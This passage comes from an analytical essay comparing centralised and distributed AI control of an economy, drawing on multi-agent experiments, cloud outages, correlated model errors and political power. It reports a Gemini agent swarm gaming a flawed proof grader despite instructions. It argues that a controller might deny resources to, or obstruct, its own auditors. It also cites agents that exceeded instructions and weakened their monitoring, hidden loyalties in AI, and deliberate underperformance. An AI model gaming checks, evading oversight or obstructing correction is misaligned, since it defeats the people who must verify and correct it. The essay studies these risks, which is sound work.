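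### The orchestrator as a weak point

An orchestrator can catch other agents' mistakes, but its own mistakes can affect the whole team. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed tasks in four systems built for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. People read the records and decided whether the orchestrator or an agent carrying out its instructions had caused each failure. They blamed the orchestrator for 67.7 per cent of the failures on average, ranging from 64 per cent in web browsing to 79 per cent in document retrieval. The orchestrator typically lost track of what the team had already done, then repeated steps or stopped too early.

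The figure probably overstates the orchestrator's share. A good orchestrator tries to work around an executor's mistake, and if that fails, the record may show a planning error. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small error in a closely connected team can pass through many exchanges until its source is hard to identify. In addition, all four systems used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the orchestrator.

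Zhu and colleagues then tried other models as the orchestrator of seven executors, on 679 tasks with checkable intermediate steps. The success rate ranged from 44 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 7 per cent with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 succeeded on only 12 per cent, although it is strong at solving problems alone. Zhu and colleagues call this a "reasoning trap", in which a model that writes long chains of reasoning before each instruction fills its working memory with its own text and attends less to the executors' reports.

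A lower reasoning setting cut the amount of text GPT-5 used by about 69 per cent and raised the share of steps it got right from 25 to 30 per cent. Long reasoning does not always hurt performance, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons at length and had the highest success rate. But the result is a reason not to choose a central controller by its performance on problems that arrive complete and correctly stated.

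Poor information from the executors was part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues measured how uncertain the orchestrator was about which executor to use next, and modelled this uncertainty as a swing that fades as the task progresses plus a slow rise as the record gets longer. The initial swing shrank from 3.16 to 0.49 on their scale when they replaced the executors' reports with correct ones, and grew to 9.85 when they inserted misleading signals. The curve has six adjustable constants and they fitted it mainly to the first six steps, so a close fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The comparison between good and bad reports is more useful because it separates the orchestrator's own limits from the quality of the reports it receives.

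Kim and colleagues' results for mixed teams appear to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that the choice of orchestrator matters a great deal. In web search, teams with strong sub-agents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the roles reversed. The Claude teams succeeded on 42 per cent of tasks with strong sub-agents and 37 per cent with a strong orchestrator. The OpenAI and Google teams differed in the same direction, by 2 and 5 points. These gaps are small, but they make sense because an orchestrator cannot combine facts that the sub-agents have not found. Long tasks that pass through many specialists depend more on keeping track of the plan, which may explain why the orchestrator mattered so much in Zhu and colleagues' results.

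### A swarm that objected to its own cheats

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind had no orchestrator. As Clark recounts in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, the company had 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents work on 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. When an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system published it in the library. Every agent's instructions prohibited cheating and warned that it would earn no credit.

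The agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. One agent then found a flaw that made the grader accept false proofs. Others learned the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the swarm had used it to pass the remaining 34 problems. Someone monitoring only the total would have seen a perfect score, even though nearly half of the accepted proofs were false.

The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Nine per cent cheated readily, and another 5 per cent refused at first but later joined in. Twenty-four per cent objected. The other 62 per cent never noticed the cheating, and many were still working on real proofs when the problems ran out. tbreak reports that all the agents had the same model and core instructions and differed only in their randomly assigned mathematical specialities. Copies of one model can therefore behave very differently once they have seen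 different things.

The rules of the experiment rewarded cheating. Each problem closed as soon as one agent submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and lose the credit to one that cheated. Agents that started honest and later cheated had also seen others break the rules without penalty, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. A test of one agent working alone would probably have missed those that cheated only after watching others succeed. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from other cases that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups.

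The objectors outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. They warned other agents, filed bug reports, proposed repairs to the grader and in one case went on strike. None of this stopped the cheating, because the objectors could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone. Their complaints went to a channel that nobody read until the run was over. The researchers, quoted by tbreak, called this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity."

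The case is only partly evidence against distributed control. The agents chose their own work, but one central grader decided what counted as success, and its flaw affected every problem. Open communication spread the false proofs but also let other agents discover them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that cutting off communication would have removed this check. A power to suspend disputed proofs might have worked better, although cheating agents could have used it against honest work.

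The Next Web also reports that the pattern appeared again in independent runs. But Google DeepMind was studying how a swarm collaborates and did not run a matching team under an orchestrator. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an orchestrator would have caught the false proofs sooner or relied on the same faulty grader.

### What carries over to an economy

Most of these agent teams shared one goal and worked on a task that somebody else had defined. In an economy, a smelter and a bakery that compete for the same power have different owners. Anthropic observes that current agents work together well when they can treat one another as tools, with clear requests and replies, but struggle as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. An economy is more like the second case. The swarm was somewhat closer to an economy because its agents competed for credit, and experiments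 on collusion let sellers pursue their own profits, but neither compared a market with a central allocation.

The team experiments also involved little local knowledge. In the Minecraft tasks, every agent could see the whole inventory, so dividing the work added messages but no new information. A factory foreman, by contrast, knows things that the centre does not. Tests in which one agent can easily see everything therefore probably understate the value of letting subsystems make decisions.

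"Distributed control" also meant something different in this experiment. Kim and colleagues' decentralised agents debated like members of a committee, and the number of turns they took rose quickly with team size. Their fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. Buyers and sellers in a market do not need such discussions, because each can respond to a price. None of the five arrangements used prices, so the rise in turns is not evidence against markets. Similarly, an orchestrator that reads everything three agents write is a poor model of a controller overseeing thousands of factories.

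The importance of how a task divides is more likely to carry over, because it does not depend on the agents being language models. Dividing power among a region's factories takes few messages, since the factories affect one another mainly through the shared limit. Rebuilding a port while ships still use it requires many interdependent decisions, and splitting those among separate firms could waste effort on coordination, as happened in Minecraft. An economy contains both kinds of problem, so a single average score for "central" or "distributed" control would leave out most of what a designer needs to know.

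Fernández Salguero proposes a fairer simulation in which planners and firms face the same production network and start with only the information they could realistically have. Researchers would vary the allocation method, the emergency reserves and the protection of rights separately to see which of them causes a difference. Firms could enter empty sectors, and planners would have to pay for new capacity and wait for it to be built. Both would also need to be able to invent products, because the present benchmark represents missed innovation only with a fixed formula.

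## How errors in a single controller spread

Most of those experiments measured average performance, but two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose each of a country's ten regions has its own controller, with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. On average, 0.1 regions fail per year. If the ten regions share one controller with the same 1 per cent chance, the average is still 0.1, because all ten fail together in one year out of a hundred. These failures can happen without ill will, unlike misuse by the controller's owners.

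With independent controllers, the chance that all ten regions fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. With a shared controller, it is 1 per cent. The shared controller would still look more reliable most of the time, because no region would fail in 99 years out of 100, compared with about 90 for separate controllers.

Sharing even one component can greatly raise the chance that all the regions fail together. Suppose a flaw in shared software accounts for a tenth of each region's risk, or 0.1 per cent a year, and the rest is independent. The chance of losing all ten regions together is then about 0.1 per cent a year, 10¹⁷ times what it would be if their risks were fully independent.

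If one region's grid collapses, the other nine can send engineers and spare transformers. If all ten collapse, help has to come from abroad, and there may be none if the same controller also runs the neighbouring countries. As long as outsiders can repair the damage, the total harm depends mainly on how many regions fail over the years, so it is about the same under central and distributed control. When nobody is left to help, the chance of all the regions failing at once matters far more. If that chance is 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in a century is 63 per cent.

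### Different models, similar mistakes

Buying the ten controllers from different companies would make their failures independent only if the companies' models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

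Random picking may be the wrong comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree too much depends on the baseline and on the choice of models and questions. For the ten regions, a simultaneous failure does the same damage whether it comes from shared training data or from a problem that would mislead any model. But the remedy depends on the cause, because buying a different model will not help with a problem that misleads them all.

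Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, work out what such similarity costs. If *N* models each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. To estimate the second term, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between an asset's price and its true value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and adding models could not bring it below 0.010. A thousand such models would therefore reduce the variance about as much as two independent ones. More capable models behaved more alike, although seven models are few to base a trend on.

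Agreement between models helps when their shared view is correct. In simulated markets that mixed language models with random traders, prices stayed closer to the true value as the proportion of models grew. Ross and colleagues then showed every model eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When only models traded, pricing errors were five to seven times the baseline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time. This was a severe test because every trader received the same false commentary and each market used a single model. It shows how much damage a shared mistake can do, but not how often one would occur or whether mixing different models would help.

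Market institutions can also break up a consensus. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings respond to the choices of AI shippers. The shippers start in extreme agreement, and the market's institutions, not the mix of models, determine whether this lasts. A controller that replaced prices with direct orders would lose this correction unless its plan included a similar mechanism.

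### Two outages

Shared faults are well documented in computing infrastructure. On 19 and 20 October 2025, an outage disrupted Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a timing flaw in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services rely. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan listing the current addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the latest plan.

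That night, one Enactor was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was new, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had already applied a much newer plan. The late Enactor overwrote this with its own older plan. The other Enactor then deleted the older plan in a routine clean-up, which left the service with no addresses. None of the three Enactors could repair this, so engineers had to do it by hand. The three copies protected the system against the loss of a location, but not against this error, because all three followed the same faulty rules.

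Engineers restored the addresses in about two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with so many of them that its attempts to reconnect timed out. Engineers had no established procedure for this. Programs already running on the servers continued to work, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could use those. But because of a defect, Amazon's Redshift data service relied on a system in Northern Virginia to check some users' credentials even in other regions, so those users could not run queries anywhere in the world.

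During a global Microsoft outage in November 2026, each failure made the next one more likely. A July update had introduced a flaw into the gateway servers that carry Microsoft 365 email. Under heavy load, the flaw made processes on a server wait for the same locked resource until the server stopped responding. According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks and caused no trouble for more than three months. Microsoft's load tests missed the flaw because they used older, weaker hardware that was less susceptible to it.

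Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the flaw on 12 November: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to working servers, which had the same flaw. Nearly 14 per cent of capacity was out of service at the start, and within two hours more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. If total traffic stays constant, losing 14 per cent of the servers raises the load on each remaining one by 16 per cent, and losing 80 per cent makes it five times as high. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the usual tools for reversing an update could not quickly undo one that was months old.

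Neither company blames AI in its account. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Microsoft explicitly ruled it out. The article also describes an indirect link between AI and another outage that week, at the US National Security Agency. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the director of national intelligence said some of the agency's systems had failed to restart after engineers installed the repairs.

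### A wrong objective applied everywhere

A controller can also work as designed and still do harm everywhere if its objective function is wrong. McAllester describes an automated economy that uses purchases to measure welfare, but acknowledges that purchases ignore differences in need, such as those between healthy and sick people.

Even where needs are equal, maximising purchases can leave people worse off. Suppose a controller can put effort into improving a product or persuading people to buy it. Extra effort adds to purchases at a rate of 10 − *q* for quality and 6 − *m* for persuasion, where *q* and *m* are the amounts of effort already put into each. People gain as much from better quality as they pay for it, but each unit of persuasion leaves them 6 worse off, because they buy things they regret. A controller that maximises purchases divides its effort as follows.

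| Total effort | Spent on quality | Spent on persuasion | Purchases | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 43 | 31.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 59 | 27.5 |

With up to 4 units of effort, purchases and welfare rise together, so a small trial would not reveal a problem. Beyond that point, persuasion increases purchases as much as quality does, and the controller splits each extra unit between them. With 10 units, purchases have nearly doubled, but people are worse off than with 4. Putting all 10 into quality would have raised welfare to 50.

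Companies in a market chase sales too, and many use persuasion. But a rival can profit by selling a more honest product, and companies do not all make the same mistakes. A single controller would make the same mistake in every region at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a related complaint about economic growth as a goal. They argue that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met, a claim other researchers dispute, and they propose satisficing, which means aiming for enough instead of as much as possible. Satisficing works only if somebody can tell how much is enough. In the example, a controller told to reach purchases of 32 with the least effort would put 4 units into quality and none into persuasion, but with a target of 59 it would use as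 much persuasion as before.

### Allocating the means of correction

People can correct a wrong objective if they notice it and still have the means to act. But a system that allocates money, energy and computing power also allocates what auditors, engineers and regulators need for their work. The argument that this makes a central controller dangerous has four premises:

- The controller's objective differs from what people want.
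- Correcting the controller takes resources.
- The controller decides who gets those resources, and its overseers have no other supply.
- The controller's objective is better served if the resources go elsewhere.

If all four hold, a controller that follows its objective will leave its overseers without the means to correct it.

The last premise can hold without hostility or even awareness. The two workshops that shared 6 units of power made goods worth 44. Giving half a unit to an inspector who audits the controller would reduce output by about 2.1. If the objective function counts only output, the audit adds nothing to it, so the optimal plan allocates no power to the inspector. A more capable controller might also work out that an audit could lead people to change its objective, and that it would then produce less of what it currently maximises. That would give it a reason to obstruct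 the audit even if the inspector used no power.

Reserving half a unit for the inspector prevents neglect, but it may not stop a controller that has a reason to obstruct the inspector. The inspector also needs data, equipment and staff, and the controller may allocate those too.

Limiting the controller's authority weakens the third premise. A controller that allocates only electricity cannot withhold an auditor's salary, although it can cut power to the auditor's computers unless they have their own generator. A controller that runs everything inside one company does not control outside suppliers, courts or competitors. The argument is therefore much weaker against these controllers than against one that allocates most of what an economy uses.

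Separate oversight also weakens the third premise, but it requires more than a separate budget. During Amazon's outage, the support centre where customers report problems switched to another region as planned, but a faulty account-checking component locked legitimate users out. AWS engineers also had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue the recovery. The means of repair depended on the systems that failed, which nobody had intended. Overseers also need authority. In Google DeepMind's swarm, the agents that objected to cheating could not remove any false proofs.

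An overseer that relies on a similar AI model may make the same mistakes as the controller and so fail to catch them. When Kim, Garg and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones, models less accurate than the grader scored too high, because they often chose the same wrong answers as the grader. If a controller makes a serious error in 1 per cent of its decisions and an auditor misses one in ten of those errors, 0.1 per cent of decisions contain an uncaught serious error. If similar training leads the auditor to miss six in ten, the figure is 0.6 per cent.

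Reports published in 2026 by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute support part of the argument. They describe agents that exceeded their instructions and, in some of OpenAI's cases, weakened the monitoring of their own work. A designer therefore cannot assume that a controller will stay within its authority just because it is instructed to. But these agents were mostly working on tasks that people had given them, and the reports do not establish that any agent was trying to secure lasting control. The overseers also kept their own money and computers, so these cases do not test the third premise. The reports cover only detected cases, so they cannot show how often agents exceed their instructions unnoticed.

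### Repair in one place

Central control can also make errors easier to fix. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, had a worldwide outage on 18 November 2025 after a change to database permissions. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change doubled the size of a file that the company uses to recognise automated traffic and sends to every machine in its network every few minutes. The software that routes traffic could not handle the larger file and failed. Engineers first suspected an attack and took about two hours to identify the file as the cause. At 14:24 they confirmed that an earlier version of the file worked, and by 14:30 they had sent it across the network and most traffic was flowing again.

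The system that had spread the fault within minutes spread the repair just as fast. Cloudflare has since completed changes that it says would have prevented the outage. Running two versions of its routing software also helped. Customers on the older version saw no errors, though some would have blocked genuine visitors by mistake.

A single system may also be easier to audit. Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that if every firm hired with the same algorithm, discrimination might be easier to detect and remove, because each outcome would follow directly from one ranking. In their simulations, a shared algorithm that averaged many firms' estimates of each candidate chose better people than the firms did separately. A controller could average several models in the same way, but this would reduce only errors the models did not share and would not protect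 against a fault in the averaging program.

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that relying on one algorithm is less harmful than its critics suppose. Their case depends partly on the number of jobs being roughly fixed, which means a shared hiring error changes who gets a job but not how many people do. That reasoning does not apply to a power grid, because a collapse leaves less power for everyone.

Suppose that pooling the regions' testing effort reduced the shared controller's chance of failure from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent. The average number of regional failures would fall from 0.1 a year to 0.01, although the chance of losing all ten regions together would still be 0.1 per cent. If *L* is the harm when one region fails and *M* the harm when all ten fail together, separate controllers cause average harm of 0.1*L* a year and the shared one causes 0.001*M*. The shared controller is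 therefore better as long as *M* is less than 100*L*. A software outage that ends within a day is unlikely to be a hundred times as bad in ten regions as in one, but a collapse that leaves nobody outside to help rebuild could easily be more than a hundred times as bad.

This comparison assumes that testing finds the flaws that matter, but Microsoft's load tests did not find them. It also assumes that engineers can still reach the controller. Cloudflare's engineers could send out a working file because the distribution system still accepted their commands, so their success is weak evidence that engineers could fix a controller that has a reason to resist repair.

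## Who commands the controller: economic and political power

Even a controller that followed its instructions perfectly would have to get them from somebody. That person could use it to harm chosen people on purpose, a different danger from the accidental harm caused by a badly written objective. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that worry about whether humans can control AI has distracted from the older problem of who controls those humans. He is exploring what he calls a tail risk, so his essay describes how things could go wrong rather than predicting that they will.

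### From allocation to political power

Suppose a region runs short of electricity on twenty evenings each winter, and each time the controller must cut off one of six similar factories. If it chooses at random, each factory can expect three or four cuts. Now suppose an official tells it to cut off one factory more often because the owner gives money to the opposition, and that factory loses power seven times. The owner can't prove anything, because random choice would cut off at least one of the six factories seven or more times in roughly one winter out of five. Other owners may still conclude that the donations were the reason and stop giving.

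Carvalho expects AI itself to offer the same kind of leverage once firms cannot work without it. A supplier could refuse to serve an opponent, or provide an AI agent that does slightly worse work than it should, which would be hard to detect. Governments could face this pressure too. If a country rented most of its cognitive labour from foreign companies, those companies could withdraw it, with an effect similar to a general strike.

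Dependence also lets a supplier take its customers' profits. Suppose a smelter pays $1 million a year for AI that replaces staff who cost $5 million a year. Once the staff have gone, hiring and training a new team would cost an extra $3 million in the first year. The supplier could then raise its price to almost $8 million before rehiring became cheaper for the smelter. A rival supplier would prevent this, unless the two colluded or the government had limited how many firms could compete.

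Companies can spend such profits on politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that American policy follows the preferences of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. They add that companies whose AI searches, summarises and selects the news also influence which arguments people hear. Companies also gain influence when the government depends on them for tax revenue. Carvalho points out that if AI displaces workers, income tax revenue falls just as more people need support, so the government has to raise the money from the AI sector and bargain with it over what to fund.

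Governments might help to create this power. Carvalho thinks competition with China and the need for economic growth will lead the United States to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, finance them, and guard their models as military secrets. With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies could buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and logistics firms. Much of the economy could end up run jointly by a few companies and the security services, even if no one planned it.

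That argument depends on advanced AI staying expensive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and Carvalho accepts that if such models keep up with the best, suppliers will lose most of their power to coerce. Some concentration could remain among companies that build applications on the models, as happened with the internet. His other main concern would also remain, because cheap AI replaces workers at least as readily as expensive AI.

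### When rulers no longer need people's work

*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops this second concern. It starts from the premise that states and large companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.

A state might spend $10,000 on schooling that raises a person's lifetime pay by $50,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, it collects an extra $15,000, which is more than it spent. If AI does most jobs and schooling adds only $10,000 to lifetime pay, the state collects $3,000 and loses $7,000. It then no longer has a financial reason to fund schooling, even though it may be far richer than before and can easily afford it.

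Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with more varied economies. Rulers of resource-rich countries can get their revenue from oil or minerals and need workers only to extract them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect because it would not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still have to pay.

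The essay's own evidence complicates the comparison, because resource income did not determine how rulers treated their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essay quotes, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which led Oman's rulers to build a welfare state.

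The curse therefore requires AI to remove both reasons rulers have to look after people. Drago and Laine think it could, since surveillance would expose plots early and armed drones could defeat an uprising. Carvalho similarly argues that European elites extended the vote and public welfare in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely because they feared unrest and needed workers.

Voters in a working democracy keep their leverage even when nobody needs their labour. Norway earns about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has one of the highest standards of living in the world. It had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found any oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Countries differ in many other ways, so this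 is suggestive evidence at best, but it implies that the order of events matters and that institutions are easier to build while rulers still need people's cooperation.

*The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) proposes that people keep their economic value by using personal AI tools trained on their own tacit knowledge, a product Drago and Laine also planned to build. They argue that a central planner would need a camera on every corner to collect what people know, and that people would resist. But if AI can learn tacit skills from recordings, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, this leverage will shrink. Drago and Laine also concede in a footnote that governments can rule a territory while badly mismanaging it. A tyrant who lacks people's local knowledge may therefore have a less efficient economy but be no weaker.

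### Seizing power without supporters

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners put tanks on the streets of Moscow and detained the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection against coups. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could do their work instead.

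Researchers describe three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The leader of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. AI systems that help build their successors could pass this loyalty on. Finally, a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its skill in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy to gain power until nobody could stop them.

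A controller of resources would make all three easier. It could withhold fuel from army units that stayed loyal to the constitution, or freeze the pay of officials who objected, without using force.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to forbid their systems from helping with coups, to enforce this even against their own executives, and to have auditors search for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent bodies, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. They think governments should set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers.

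Buying from several suppliers has a drawback. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems, an army with a single supplier has a 10 per cent chance that all its systems are compromised. With three equal suppliers, the chance that most of its systems are compromised falls to about 3 per cent, but the chance that at least some are rises to 27 per cent. The army is safer only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones.

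An AI that refused illegal orders could be a better safeguard than soldiers, who can be frightened or bribed. But it would need to recognise an illegal order even during a disputed election, when both sides claim to be acting legally, and it would need protection from being secretly retrained beforehand. No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so the case for these measures rests on reasoning about what AI could do.

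In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also warned that a small elite could gain effective control of the world's main political and economic decisions through gradual changes, without any deliberate grab for power. Safeguards designed to detect plotters would miss this. She favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI, along with better tools for understanding what is going on.

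### Keeping one set of goals in force

Tyrannies have always ended eventually. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. They define AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and lock-in as the point after which important, previously uncertain features of the long-term future can turn out in far fewer ways.

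To last for a very long time, a regime needs an extremely low risk of collapse. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million. Finnveden and colleagues list the main reasons past governments did not last nearly that long. Subjects rebelled, or foreign powers invaded, as when the Allies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders aged and died, and their successors wanted different things. New technology spread new values, as printing helped to spread Protestantism.

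AGI could weaken each of these. An institution could store its goals as an AI mind able to judge new situations, and use many copies and error correction to keep the record exact. AI systems would not age. If one drifted from its original goals through experience, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it to judge the drifted one, or have many copies with different experiences vote. Voting removes random drift, but it fails if a shared experience moves most of the copies in the same direction. A very cautious institution could respond by shielding its systems from unsettling ideas, or by halting progress in philosophy and technology.

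The institution could start out less stable than this and still last. If it had a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first decade and halved that risk every decade afterwards, its chance of never falling would be about 81 per cent. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent a decade, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 38,000.

Besides AGI, the argument requires a reliable way to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, which nobody has yet found. It also requires an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, set up by a large majority of the world's powers or by whoever defeated them. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that such an institution could preserve information and fend off outside threats, but less certain that it could keep its AI systems faithful. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because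 an institution willing to accept stagnation could achieve it.

"AGI and Lock-in" claims only that lock-in would be feasible and mostly leaves aside how likely it is. Lock-in could also serve good ends. People might want to make a ban on certain weapons or a set of basic rights permanent, while leaving everything else open to democratic change. But a controller that could protect voting for a million years could also protect a dictatorship for that long, so the outcome would depend heavily on who was in charge when the controller became stable.

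### Who holds AI capacity now

A few companies already own most of the hardware that runs AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The exact figure is uncertain, because the estimates rely partly on company disclosures and outside analysts, and another Epoch AI summary gives the share as about two-thirds. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed.

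Owning the chips is different from having the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, get nearly all of their computing capacity from these large owners. Google is unusual in that it designs chips, owns huge numbers of them and builds leading models. Epoch AI thinks that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, although their share may grow a good deal within a few years.

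This does not give the five owners control over an economy. They compete with one another, rent much of their capacity to customers who decide how to use it, and have no authority over anyone else's steel or electricity. Spending on AI facilities is approaching $1 trillion a year, but that is less than 1 per cent of world output. However, if two or three of the owners refused to supply a developer, it and the businesses that rely on its models could struggle to find enough capacity elsewhere. This is an early form of the leverage Carvalho worries about, though it is divided among several owners.

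### Whether centralisation is the problem

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether people can hold the powerful to account. Norway supports this view, since a central authority manages its oil money and the public benefits. But a controller that allocates the income of journalists, judges, opposition parties and its own auditors could cut them off, whatever the constitution says about their independence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise a slower version of this concern. If AI lowers the return on learning, people may invest less in education, which is associated with stable democracy and active citizenship. They consider the size of this effect an open question.

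Rejecting a public controller would not keep power dispersed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the ten largest American companies account for about 38 per cent of stock market value, double their share in 2010. This happened without a central planner. Parson thinks private companies pursuing profit might build most of the capabilities of Max, his imaginary economic controller. If a few of these companies came to run much of the economy, a government might take over their systems and use them for public purposes. Parson recognises that this would be a revolutionary change, with the risk of violence that such changes usually carry. The systems might also be unsuitable, because a company does not need to measure harm to outsiders or how well people's lives are going.

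Carvalho would act earlier. He wants competition policy to limit how much economic control a company can accumulate, even when its prices are low, and he wants rich countries outside the United States to develop their own AI. Such a competition policy gives up some of the gains from coordination to keep more than one centre of power.

A public controller could also spread wealth more widely than private owners would. Norway's oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A 3 per cent return would give each person about $9,000 a year. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention similar funds and universal dividends as ways AI profits could be shared, without endorsing them. However, *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a state that taxed AI heavily to pay for a basic income could fall behind states that did not. The controller could also punish opponents by stopping their payments.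 Owning shares in the fund outright, with courts able to enforce their claims, would make people more secure than receiving an allowance.

### Could voters set the objective?

If the state ran Max, somebody would have to set Parson's four numbers, which determine how much weight to give such things as equality, the future and the environment. Parson suggests that a legislature could write them into law and revise them every few years, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could decide. Carvalho also favours choosing some representatives by lot, though for legislatures in general.

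When people vote on several numbers at once, majority preferences can form a cycle, a problem the French mathematician Condorcet identified in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal groups of voters are choosing between packages that favour the poor, the future or the environment. The first group ranks them in that order. The second prefers the future, then the environment, then the poor. The third prefers the environment, then the poor, then the future. Two-thirds of voters then prefer favouring the poor to favouring the future, two-thirds prefer the future to the environment, and two-thirds prefer the environment to the poor. If voters choose between two packages and the winner then faces the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

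Voting on each number separately avoids this if every voter has a favourite value and likes other values less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats any alternative. But someone's preferred weight on the future may depend on how much the controller does for the poor today, which would make the votes hard to separate.

Parson considers capture the biggest risk in setting the objective. Max is supposed to stop companies from profiting through market power, yet anyone who could bias Max's decisions even slightly would gain more than any monopolist, and the bias might look like a neutral calculation. Limiting the political choice to four broad numbers helps, because no discount rate singles out one company for a favour. Technical staff make the detailed decisions later, when they turn those numbers into particular taxes.

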